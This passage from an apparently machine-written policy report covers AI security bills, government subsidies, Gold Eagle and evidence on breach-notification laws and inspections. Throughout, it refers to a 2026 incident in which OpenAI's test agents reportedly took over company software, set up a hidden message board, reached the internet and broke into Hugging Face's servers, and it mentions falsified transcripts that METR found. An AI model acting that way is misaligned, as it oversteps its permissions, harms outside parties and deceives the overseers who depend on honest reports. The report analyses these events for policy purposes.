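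A new European directive treats software, including AI, as a product if it goes on sale after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product do not have to prove that its maker was careless. Only individuals, such as an injured patient, can claim, so the directive would not help a company whose servers an AI agent had broken into. Under any form of liability, the victim also has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward.

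### The proposals in Congress and the White House Accord

The table shows where the main American proposals stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | In House committees since 23 July |
| Trahan's revision of it | Stronger state laws survive; wider incident reporting; audits of AI that helps build new AI | Summary published 19 November, without bill text |
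| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ability to shut systems down; incident reports within 15 days | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review before release | In two House committees |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Safety plans, incident reports, outside checks, emergency powers | Outline published 19 November |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Board to investigate incidents | Introduced in the House |
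| Anthropic's draft | Safety plans, registered evaluators, incident reports, court-ordered halts | Private draft |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and outside audits | Signed 29 September; voluntary |

Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins. Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the Kill Switch bill, wants it passed before then. In the new Congress, Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Their Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so any law will need some Republican support. Lau and colleagues also relay a report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to her changes.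 The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, who said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The White House Accord includes several of the same measures, but no penalties. In the one-page document, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the work. The accord says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

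The promises could still have some legal effect if the FTC treats breaking one as deceiving customers. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that such cooperation among rivals may raise antitrust concerns. A statute that set the standards would reduce the antitrust risk.

### Which of these would have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The Kill Switch bill probably wouldn't have covered the breach, for two reasons. It applies to systems that a company offers to outsiders, and it counts only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach. But the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, before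 anyone had disclosed the breach, so they probably didn't write the bill in response to it.

A testing exemption is reasonable because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and would otherwise have to report every successful experiment. Limiting the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test would spare them those reports while still requiring developers to report an agent that breaks into another company.

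The American AI Security Act would not have helped either, because the NSA's review comes just before release. The EU's AI Act generally exempts testing of a model before it goes on the market. California's law was in force, but nobody was injured, so the breach did not meet its test for loss of control. The California law also covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer, which might include the falsified transcripts that METR found. However, the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that the transcripts did not.

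The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because its reporting rules also apply to models in internal use. It does not define "loss of control", but the ordinary meaning of the phrase seems to cover agents taking over a company's software and getting onto the internet against its wishes. OpenAI might argue that it never lost control of agents it could still switch off. It discovered the takeover on 5 July, so a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines. If the improvised message board and internet access that staff noticed in late May were enough to require a report, it would have been due more than a month earlier.

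A report to the Commerce Department would not by itself have stopped anything. Officials could have asked why OpenAI was restarting its tests, but an emergency order requires the risk of a catastrophe far larger than this breach. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events. A power to order a short pause in a particular test would let them act on smaller ones, with little burden on the developer.

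Ortega's scheme covers only systems the public can use, though he notes that developers could in principle also write national security cases to cover internal use. In a case for its tests, OpenAI would surely have claimed that the agents could not reach the internet. What staff saw in late May would have disproved that claim, and the 24 hours would have started without any argument over the meaning of "control".

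The voluntary Accord is also more relevant to the breach than several of the bills are. It covers training as well as release, and lists hacking and unintended access among the risks to prevent. But it gives no one outside the company a right to be told about such incidents, and OpenAI already had monitors that raised an alarm in June.

### Federal rules and state rules

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. Disagreement over whether it should preempt state AI laws has complicated federal legislation since 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt those that "impose undue burdens" (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). A draft bill that Obernolte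 and Trahan released in June would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

Their FRONTIER Act is narrower. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks. It targets laws including those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on the same three subjects. Trahan's revision would instead set a federal floor, overriding only weaker state laws. Lieu and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also want a floor.

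Technology companies want one set of rules. The trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA, on its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, and CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025. The burden from frontier safety laws alone looks much smaller. For example, a developer that must report an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

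Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the Obernolte–Trahan legislation turned a floor into a "federal ceiling", ArcaMax reports. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute supports the FRONTIER Act but wants state laws to stay until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases. The bill's safety plans and audits would not be due until at least a year after it became law, so if state rules lapsed at once, developers would have fewer duties in the meantime than they have now.

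With a federal floor, courts would have to decide which law protects people more. That is easy if one law gives developers 15 days to report an incident and the other gives them 72 hours. It is harder if a state requires developers to publish incident reports that federal law keeps confidential, because publication can warn other potential victims but also show other attackers what to do.

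## How can a government help without regulating?

A government can improve AI security without imposing new rules on companies, by supplying protection itself or paying for it. It can warn a laboratory that foreign spies are targeting its models, fund a data centre that no company would build, or help a hospital repair its software. A rich enough company could buy some of this help, but no company can lawfully intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages or have a job applicant prosecuted for lying about his contacts abroad.

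### How experts ranked the options

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues tried to rank such measures. They began with five interviews, having invited 30 people, and then held a workshop for 14 experts, half of them from industry. The 14 rated the importance of each proposed project from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. Seven other experts scored the effort each project would take. The formula for cost-effectiveness was

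importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1)),

which favours easy projects that few people are already working on.

| Measure | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence for laboratories | 46.8 | 0.14 |
| Joint public and private investment in security | 38.5 | 0.17 |
| Background checks on sensitive staff | 24.2 | 0.48 |
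| Open collection of security tools and guidance | 8.8 | 2.29 |

The order at the top of the importance list means little. If one of the 14 experts had rated research on secure code a 5 instead of a 4, its average would have risen by about 6.4 points, enough to move it from fifth place to first. The experts disagreed much more about deterrence than about sharing intelligence, so sharing intelligence arguably has firmer support.

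Three of the researchers work at Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming (simulated attacks), security assessments and audits. Irregular's staff helped design the study, and audit protocols and red-teaming specifications received two of the three best cost-effectiveness scores. This doesn't prove bias, since outside experts rated importance and effort. But Irregular doesn't sell deterrence or intelligence sharing, so the case for those is easier to trust.

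### Deterrence, intelligence and vetting

Gekker and colleagues want a deterrence strategy that combines a detailed, mostly classified plan for officials with a shorter, vaguer public statement. The aim is to make foreign intelligence services expect sanctions or diplomatic penalties if they steal a model's weights. American officials can usually work out who was behind a major cyberattack, but they find it harder to prove in public. If the government states which models it will defend, spies can also learn which ones are worth stealing. Deterrence does little to stop a thief who expects to go unnoticed.

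A government can help more directly by sharing intelligence. Suppose an agency learns from an intercepted message that foreign hackers can get into a remote-access program that a laboratory uses. Analysts remove anything that would reveal the source, then warn a laboratory employee who has a security clearance. The laboratory replaces the program, searches its logs and reports what it finds to the agency, which can then warn other laboratories.

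Sharing classified information with a laboratory works only if somebody there has a security clearance and the company's lawyers let it reply. IFP proposes faster clearances for key staff. Gekker and colleagues suggest a membership body like those through which American banks and hospitals exchange warnings, with legal protection for companies that report in good faith. Such protection can lapse, as the American law that shields companies when they share information about cyber threats did for six weeks in autumn 2025. Laboratories also have information that governments need. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence.

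Governments could also help laboratories check their staff. A commercial background check typically covers criminal records and past employers, while a government investigation also covers debts, foreign contacts, travel and drug use. Gekker and colleagues cite North Korean operatives who got remote jobs at American companies with stolen identities. The government could extend its clearance system to the laboratories, or run selected checks without granting a clearance. IFP points to the nuclear industry as a precedent.

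These checks are intrusive and can cover mental health treatment. American clearances are generally limited to citizens, while AI laboratories recruit worldwide. A sensible policy would check only the people who can copy the weights or change the systems that protect them.

### Public money for protection against states

Gekker and colleagues estimate that laboratories could pay for RAND's security level 3 (SL3) within about a year and SL4 within two to three years. SL5, which should stop the most capable states, would take at least five years and need government help.

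A government could subsidize protection, but the subsidy might have to be large. The developer imagined earlier, which would bear $100 million of a $900 million loss, would spend nothing on extra protection against a foreign intelligence service, although spending about $90 million would be best for society. If the government paid half the cost, the developer would still buy nothing, because even the first dollar of protection saves it only 40 cents. The government would have to pay more than 60 percent before the developer bought any. To reach the best level, it would have to pay 89 percent, the share of the loss that falls on other people, and would more or less be buying the protection itself.

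Under IFP's proposal, the government would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then build small pilots that run finished models but don't train new ones. It would then move to full-scale centres, which it would own and operate through partnerships like those at the Energy Department's laboratories. Every quarter, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack strategically important AI systems using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords, a combination that commercial testers can't fully replicate. The systems' owners would have to repair critical weaknesses quickly.

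The essay's main argument is that the country should have the option of SL5 without having to use it at once. This argument is more persuasive for the pilots than for the far more expensive full-scale centres. A pilot could protect a model found to be dangerous only after training, and would show whether the larger project was worth building. A full-scale centre designed now might not suit the chips of 2031. The essay's proposal and the one in *AI Security Priorities* are not fully independent, since Sella Nevo wrote the essay and is a senior author of the paper.

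### Gold Eagle

Most of the American government's help in 2026 was for ordinary software that attackers might use AI to break into. The June 2026 order called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the White House launched one, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

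AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can deal with them. If three companies scan the same free program, its volunteer maintainers may get three reports of one flaw, along with a hundred false alarms. The White House's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse is supposed to prevent duplicate scans and confirm which flaws are real. An official told Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, that a team of government and industry engineers would then decide which flaws to fix first and work on the fixes.

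Organizations need to sort the security flaws that matter most from the rest. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, only one of which attackers were already using, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). By then Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 for the year, and CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of those that attackers exploit. A small hospital that could tell which 26 mattered would save a great deal of work, although it can't know in advance which flaw attackers will exploit next.

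But flaws still have to be fixed after they are found, and this can take months. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), 45 percent of the IT service providers that ENISA surveyed in the EU took more than three months to install critical updates on critical systems. Gold Eagle can't order anyone to install them faster. Before the launch, an opinion piece in CyberScoop warned against creating something that "functions like a committee" and stalls at the hard part. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that the government and most private organisations still lack the basic processes for acting on reports, though Luta is a security firm and may have a commercial interest in that view.

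Companies may also hesitate to contribute. At the launch, the White House didn't name the participating companies or explain how it would protect what they sent, and a store of unrepaired flaws is an obvious target for spies. The experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government had oversold the project, but that the project could help organisations decide what to fix first. That seems about right, and a public count of repaired flaws would show whether the project helps.

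### Defensive tools for hospitals, banks and utilities

The same order requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate, according to Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026). A hospital could use a model to search its booking software for flaws before an attacker finds them. But if its only technician is overworked, a second technician may help more than a list of 400 flaws.

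Kertai and Castro, in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, propose a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits for using frontier models to find and reduce flaws in critical or widely used systems. They argue that this is clearly worthwhile because cyberattacks cost the country tens of billions of dollars a year. But the programme would prevent only part of that loss. If recipients match the money dollar for dollar, total spending would be $1 billion. If yearly losses are $50 billion, the programme would pay for itself by preventing losses equal to 2 percent of one year's total, which is quite possible, particularly if the money goes to software that thousands of organisations share.

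CISA has to do much of this work with fewer people. It had about 3,300 employees in January 2025, and roughly a third had left by the end of that year. The administration proposed cutting the agency's budget of about $3 billion by nearly $500 million for 2026. The June order also directs officials to look for money for AI security tools and to widen federal cyber hiring, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. New recruits will need time to replace the experience and contacts that CISA lost.

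### Purchasing, research and insurance

Governments can also use their purchasing power. The Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill proposed physical security and cybersecurity requirements for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon, covering threats from disloyal employees and suppliers as well as hackers.

The government has less bargaining power when it buys at a steep discount. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1, and an agency that depends on such a product will find it harder to insist on expensive safeguards. Officials can also use purchasing power for purposes other than security. CPO Magazine notes that Anthropic was on a federal blacklist even as the NSA and CISA were reportedly using its Mythos model to look for weaknesses in government code. If officials can exclude a vendor for reasons unrelated to security,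 vendors have less reason to think that better security will win them contracts.

Research grants suit work that everyone could use but no company would fund. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final, the entries found 86 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 68 percent. Planted flaws may be easier than real ones, but the entries also found 18 real flaws. The finalists agreed to release their systems for anyone to use. IFP wants similar programmes for AI developers' own software, including mathematical proofs that a program can't do certain things.

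Governments could also support insurance. An insurer can cope with one hospital's agent failing, but if a thousand hospitals use the same model, they may all claim in the same week. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A public backstop would pay part of the largest losses so that insurers could keep covering the rest.

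The American terrorism insurance scheme, created in 2002, is an example. Once the industry's losses from an attack pass $200 million, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums from the previous year, and the government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and 20 percent of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million, and can recover some of it later through a charge on policies.

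Neither the United States nor Britain has such a scheme for AI. A free scheme would reward carelessness, because insurers would have less reason to check whether a developer secures its model weights. The government could charge for the cover and limit it to policies that require basic controls. But it would have to set the price with almost no record of large AI losses, and a price that is too low would be a hidden subsidy to the riskiest developers.

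### The government's own agents

A government doesn't need a new law to secure the AI agents it runs. Gekker and colleagues point out that an agent has an insider's access to a system but can act on a scale that could overwhelm the usual checks on insiders. They suggest tying extra oversight to particular powers, so that a government agency would have to review an agent again before letting it change system settings or create other agents.

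The directive that CISA (2026) issued on 10 June covers security updates for software in general, although Federal News Network had expected CISA to order agencies to secure their large language models. Agencies must repair the most dangerous flaws within 3 days and others within 14 or 60, while the least dangerous can wait for the next upgrade, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. The directive doesn't bind contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with any that run their systems, as the law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

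The deadlines help only when an update exists, and no update eliminates prompt injection. An agency that meets every deadline still has to limit what its AI agents can open and where they can send data.

Britain's government also has older security problems. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that 58 critical government computer systems had significant security gaps, and that one in three cybersecurity posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff. In January 2026 the government published the Government Cyber Action Plan, which includes more than £210 million and a new central unit to hold departments to account. In the plan, the government conceded that it could not meet its earlier target of protecting the whole public sector against known weaknesses by 2030. The plan's first phase runs until April 2027, so it is too early to judge the results. Departments that add AI agents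 to insecure old systems in the meantime will make those systems harder to secure.

### Paying for nothing, and other problems

Subsidies can pay companies for what they would have done anyway. The developer in the earlier example would spend $10 million of its own money on protection against ordinary criminals. A flat grant of $10 million would replace that spending, and the risk of a breach would stay at 20 percent. If the government instead paid half of the security bill, total spending would rise to about $18 million and the risk would fall to 14 percent. The government would pay about $9 million, slightly less than the grant. Waste is less likely with SL5, because a developer that would buy none of the protection on its own has no spending for the government to replace.

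Partnership can also lead to capture by industry, making officials as reluctant to offend a laboratory as testers who depend on its invitation. Gekker and colleagues propose independent audits, possibly under a joint board of government and industry, to keep either side from dominating. But a board that includes the laboratories is a rather weak safeguard against their influence. It would be safer to separate help from enforcement, as American aviation does, and to publish who gets public money and for what.

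The hardest problem is that help reaches only those who accept it. English hospitals received an alert weeks before the WannaCry attack, but many didn't act on it. A government can partly avoid this problem by repairing shared software at its source, because automatic updates can carry the fix to thousands of organisations, including those that have never heard of Gold Eagle. That approach doesn't work with a developer that declines to guard its weights or hides an escaped agent. Offering that developer more money might work, but it would also encourage other developers to hold out for payment.

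## Do security rules and agencies work?

Security rules can improve security even at developers who would refuse help, but only if the rules change what those developers do. Hardly anyone has measured whether AI rules have this effect, because the binding ones are new and much of what happens under them is confidential. The best evidence comes from older rules on ordinary computer security and on other dangers. Even there, researchers struggle to find a comparison group, because when a rule applies to every firm, there are none left to compare them with.

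### Telling people about breaches

In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell people when thieves might have their personal data, and by 2018 all fifty states had such a law. Because states adopted these laws at different times, the result was close to an experiment. Supporters hoped that victims would protect themselves and that companies would improve their security to avoid embarrassment.

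Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used complaints sent to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009 to compare changes in states that adopted a disclosure law with changes in states that had not yet done so. They concluded that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 percent on average. An earlier manuscript by Romanosky and colleagues put the reduction at 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. A still earlier draft, which Schneier discussed in 2008 in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, found only 2 percent. The complaints did not separate thefts caused by breaches from those with other causes, such as a stolen wallet, so the percentages describe all reported identity theft.

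Breach notification laws may work better when companies have to tell state regulators. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the law. Basic notification laws reduced reported identity theft by about 3 to 5 percent, while a duty to notify state regulators reduced it by about 10 percent. When states made firms disclose even breaches that the firms judged low-risk, reports rose by about 5 percent. Kesari calls such laws counterproductive, but people who receive more warning letters may simply notice and report more theft.

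Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied breaches instead of identity theft and found no fall in their number or size, or in later misuse of the data. They describe these results as precisely estimated nulls. But the count of breaches is a poor measure because the laws cause more breaches to be disclosed. If breaches fell by 10 percent while the share that became known rose from 50 to 56 percent, the count would barely change. It is harder to explain the lack of a fall in misuse this way.

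Embarrassment may also put less pressure on companies than legislators assumed. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) studied the theft of 56 million card numbers from the hardware chain Home Depot in 2014. They compared sales at 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with sales at 114 stores farther from one. Angry customers could easily switch only if they shopped near a Lowe's, yet sales at those stores did no worse than at the others over 20 weeks.

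Hydari and colleagues therefore suggest that disclosure laws may be ineffective, but a study of one retailer is not enough to establish this. Their sales estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall of 16 percent, though the figures for customer visits make a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely. The data also come from only one bank's debit cards.

Kesari's result about regulators is the most relevant to AI, because incident reports under the new AI laws mostly go to officials. The analogy is loose, since a few AI developers sell to large businesses that may be choosier than people buying paint. Victims still need to act on what they learn. Fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint took up free credit monitoring, according to the manuscript by Romanosky and colleagues. Hugging Face, by contrast, had strong reasons to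 revoke its stolen credentials and did so before OpenAI asked.

### Warnings and deadlines

One of the few randomised experiments in computer security tested whether simple warnings work. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read the memory of many web servers. Three weeks later Durumeric and colleagues emailed a random half of the operators whose systems were still vulnerable, then waited about a week before emailing the rest. In that time about 40 percent of the warned operators fixed the flaw, compared with 27 percent of the others (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014). The warnings therefore helped considerably, though most of the operators who received one had still not fixed the flaw when the comparison ended.

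A government can also set deadlines for fixing security flaws. Since November 2021, federal agencies have had to fix the flaws on CISA's list of actively exploited vulnerabilities by set dates. Other organisations can ignore the list, so they serve as a rough comparison group. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used scans of more than a million organisations by Bitsight, the security ratings company where Edwards works. Federal agencies fixed 63 percent more of the flaws on time than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, 54 percent of fixes by agencies were on time, against 34 percent elsewhere.

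Some of that gap may not be due to the order. Edwards found that organisations with more employees fix flaws faster, and federal agencies are large. He did not compare the agencies with their own record before 2021, and the scans could detect only about a fifth of the listed flaws, all on internet-facing systems. He also measured repairs rather than break-ins, and an intruder who got in before a repair may still be there afterwards. This is presumably why CISA now tells agencies to check for intruders in certain cases.

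Deadlines are also harder to meet when the number of flaws to fix keeps growing. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) quotes figures from the annual report of the telecoms company Verizon, which covers organisations of many kinds. These organisations fully fixed 26 percent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The security firm Qualys, which supplied data for the report, found that the number of instances to fix had grown by 78 percent. If the two sets of figures can be combined, organisations made about a fifth more repairs than before and still fell behind. As AI finds flaws faster, a mandate without more staff may mostly change which flaws organisations fix first.

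This evidence applies well to the ordinary software around an AI model, but poorly to the model itself. Edwards could see from outside who had installed an update, but nobody can scan the internet for models that obey hidden instructions, and there is no update to install.

### Certificates and the firms that want them

Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that began in 2014, certifies organisations that have five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, control over user accounts and defences against malware. A firm answers a questionnaire to get the basic certificate, and an assessor tests its systems for Cyber Essentials Plus. The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims.

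That figure could be almost entirely due to which firms apply. Suppose careful firms make one claim per 100 firms each year and careless firms make 13. If only careful firms apply, certified firms will make 92 percent fewer claims than careless ones even if the certificate does nothing. A fair test would follow similar firms, only some of which had to get the certificate.

Two other pieces of evidence avoid this problem, though each has its own. Such and colleagues (2019) checked 200 known flaws against the networks of small companies and found that the five controls would protect against nearly all of them, at least in part. This shows the controls can work when applied properly, but the study looked at attacks that use widely available tools, not attacks by skilled intruders. The wealth manager St. James's Place required its more than 2,000 partner firms to get the Plus certificate, so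 careless firms had to get it too. The company reported 80 percent fewer security incidents afterwards, but it had no control group and was judging its own policy.

A similar certificate for AI agents could plausibly stop careless mistakes, such as giving a booking agent access to every record. Certificates for stronger products have a different weakness. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, an evaluator may pass a product with known flaws if exploiting them would take an attacker too much time and skill. Sistany points out that these certificates come up for review when the product changes or the certificate expires, not when AI reduces the time and skill an attack takes.

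### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction for the approach to Washington. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but not TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it, and NASA took over the reports a year later.

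The scheme now has well over a million reports, and flying has become much safer. Barnett (2020) calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight, worldwide, fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017. No one can say how much of that is due to confidential reports, because engines, cockpit warnings and training improved in the same decades, and there was no comparable airline industry without a reporting scheme. The effect of independent accident investigation can't be isolated either. The US National Transportation Safety Board says that recipients adopt more than 80 percent of its recommendations, though it can't order them to. This is good evidence that the board influences safety practice, but only indirect evidence that its work reduces deaths.

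Medicine borrowed incident reporting with less obvious success. Howell and colleagues (2015) found no association between the number of incidents English hospitals reported and their death rates. A hospital may report many incidents because it is dangerous or just because it is honest about them, and the same may be true of an AI developer.

The TWA case closely resembles what happened in 2026, when Anthropic looked for escaped agents only after OpenAI had announced one. Sharing reports of near misses would probably have helped then. But the NASA scheme relies on reports from individual pilots, who gain some protection from penalties by reporting. An AI company's lawyers review its reports, which might also be useful to its rivals.

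### Inspections and paperwork

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required US federal agencies to document the security of each computer system and have an official approve it, usually every three years. John Streufert, then the State Department's chief information security officer, told Congress in 2010 that his department had spent $133 million over six years on 95,000 pages of these documents, or $1,400 a page. The documents were often out of date soon after they were printed. The Office of Personnel Management was subject to the same law when hackers stole the background-check records of 21.5 million people from it.

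Streufert's department then began scanning its computers every few days, grading each office on the weaknesses found, and telling the people in charge what to fix first. By its own measure, risk fell by about 90 percent in a year. Congress's auditors later noted that the system covered only computers running Windows and did not capture every kind of risk. A department will also naturally do well on a score it designs itself. Even so, the contrast suggests that the earlier failure came from the periodic paperwork rather than the obligation itself.

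Better evidence for inspection comes from workplace safety. California chose some high-hazard workplaces for inspection at random, and Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected businesses with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected businesses, and the researchers detected no harm to jobs, sales or business survival. Random selection avoids the doubt that applies to the Cyber Essentials evidence. But the result applies less directly to AI security, because an inspector can see an unguarded saw more easily than a badly isolated test network, and workplace injuries are common enough to count.

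AI governance frameworks could easily repeat the mistake of 2002. In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) checked five leading security and AI frameworks against ten causes of failure in government bodies and found that none dealt in enough detail with staff who use AI tools without permission. A ministry could follow all five while its employees paste confidential letters into a public chatbot. The researchers reviewed only documents, and they have no data on whether ministries that follow the frameworks have fewer leaks.

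### What rules cost

The most quoted estimate of the cost of European technology regulation concerns a privacy law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The law took effect in May 2018. It gave people more control over their personal data and required app developers to ask permission for many uses of it. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the apps to the law, and report that the number of new apps entering the store fell by half. ITIF (2022), a think tank, quotes the more exact figure of 47.2 percent for the fall in new apps.

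Janßen and colleagues' larger claim is that the law reduced the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third. They base this on a model of the app market that compares the long run with and without the law. Most of the loss comes from apps that were never written, some of which would have become popular. The estimate doesn't count gains in privacy, but there were some, since NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* describes European apps as less intrusive after the law.

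Within days of the study's publication, Kollnig and Binns (2022) objected in *Response* that it had no control condition and left out a key variable, and so probably overestimated the exits. Google was itself removing apps from the store in these years, and said it had removed more than 700,000 for breaking its policies in 2017 alone. The objection is strong against the claim about exits but less decisive against the fall in new apps, which removing old ones wouldn't directly cause. Stricter store rules might also have discouraged some newcomers, however.

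Demirer and colleagues (2024), who used a proper comparison group, also found evidence that the GDPR raised firms' costs. They compared European firms with similar American ones and found that the Europeans stored 26 percent less data two years after the law took effect. They estimated that it had raised the cost of data by about 20 percent. The law was partly intended to make firms store less personal data, so not all of the reduction is a loss.

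The GDPR covers a one-person app developer as well as Google. California's main AI safety duties fall on companies earning over $500 million a year, so the app study has very little bearing on those duties. It is more relevant to the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, which will also apply to small firms, and to any licence a start-up would need before launching.

### What is known about AI itself

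*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the closest thing to a test of voluntary AI promises. It scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

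The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights, because Wang and colleagues scored only what each company had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons for not describing its defences. They also could not tell whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly says the public needs more information to judge whether developers follow their later safety frameworks. For weights, companies could provide this by letting an outside inspector check their defences and publish only the result.

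The evidence that government testing leads to repairs comes from individual cases. OpenAI quickly repaired flaws that American testers found in ChatGPT Agent, but they found them after the product had gone on sale, so the case does not show that testing prevents unsafe releases. OpenAI has also said that more than a dozen reports from the UK AI Security Institute led to some engineering fixes and some changes in how it enforces its policies. It did not publish a list of the findings it did not act on. There appears to be no study that compares tested models with untested ones, or that counts how many of the testers' findings a developer had fixed by release day.

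The new reporting laws have produced no public data yet. California's emergency services office will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027 at the earliest, and the EU AI Office doesn't have to publish the reports it receives. A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret, because California's definition of an incident leaves out most escapes in which nobody gets hurt. GAO's experts named insufficient data sharing as one of the main problems in using AI for cybersecurity, and it is an equally serious problem for anyone trying to evaluate the rules.

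### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the measures by how well researchers have tested them, from the strongest evidence to the weakest. A higher rank doesn't necessarily mean that a measure does more good.

| Measure | Best evidence | Result | Relevance to AI security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspections | Randomised, 818 workplaces | 9.4 percent fewer injuries | Moderate, if inspectors know what to look for |
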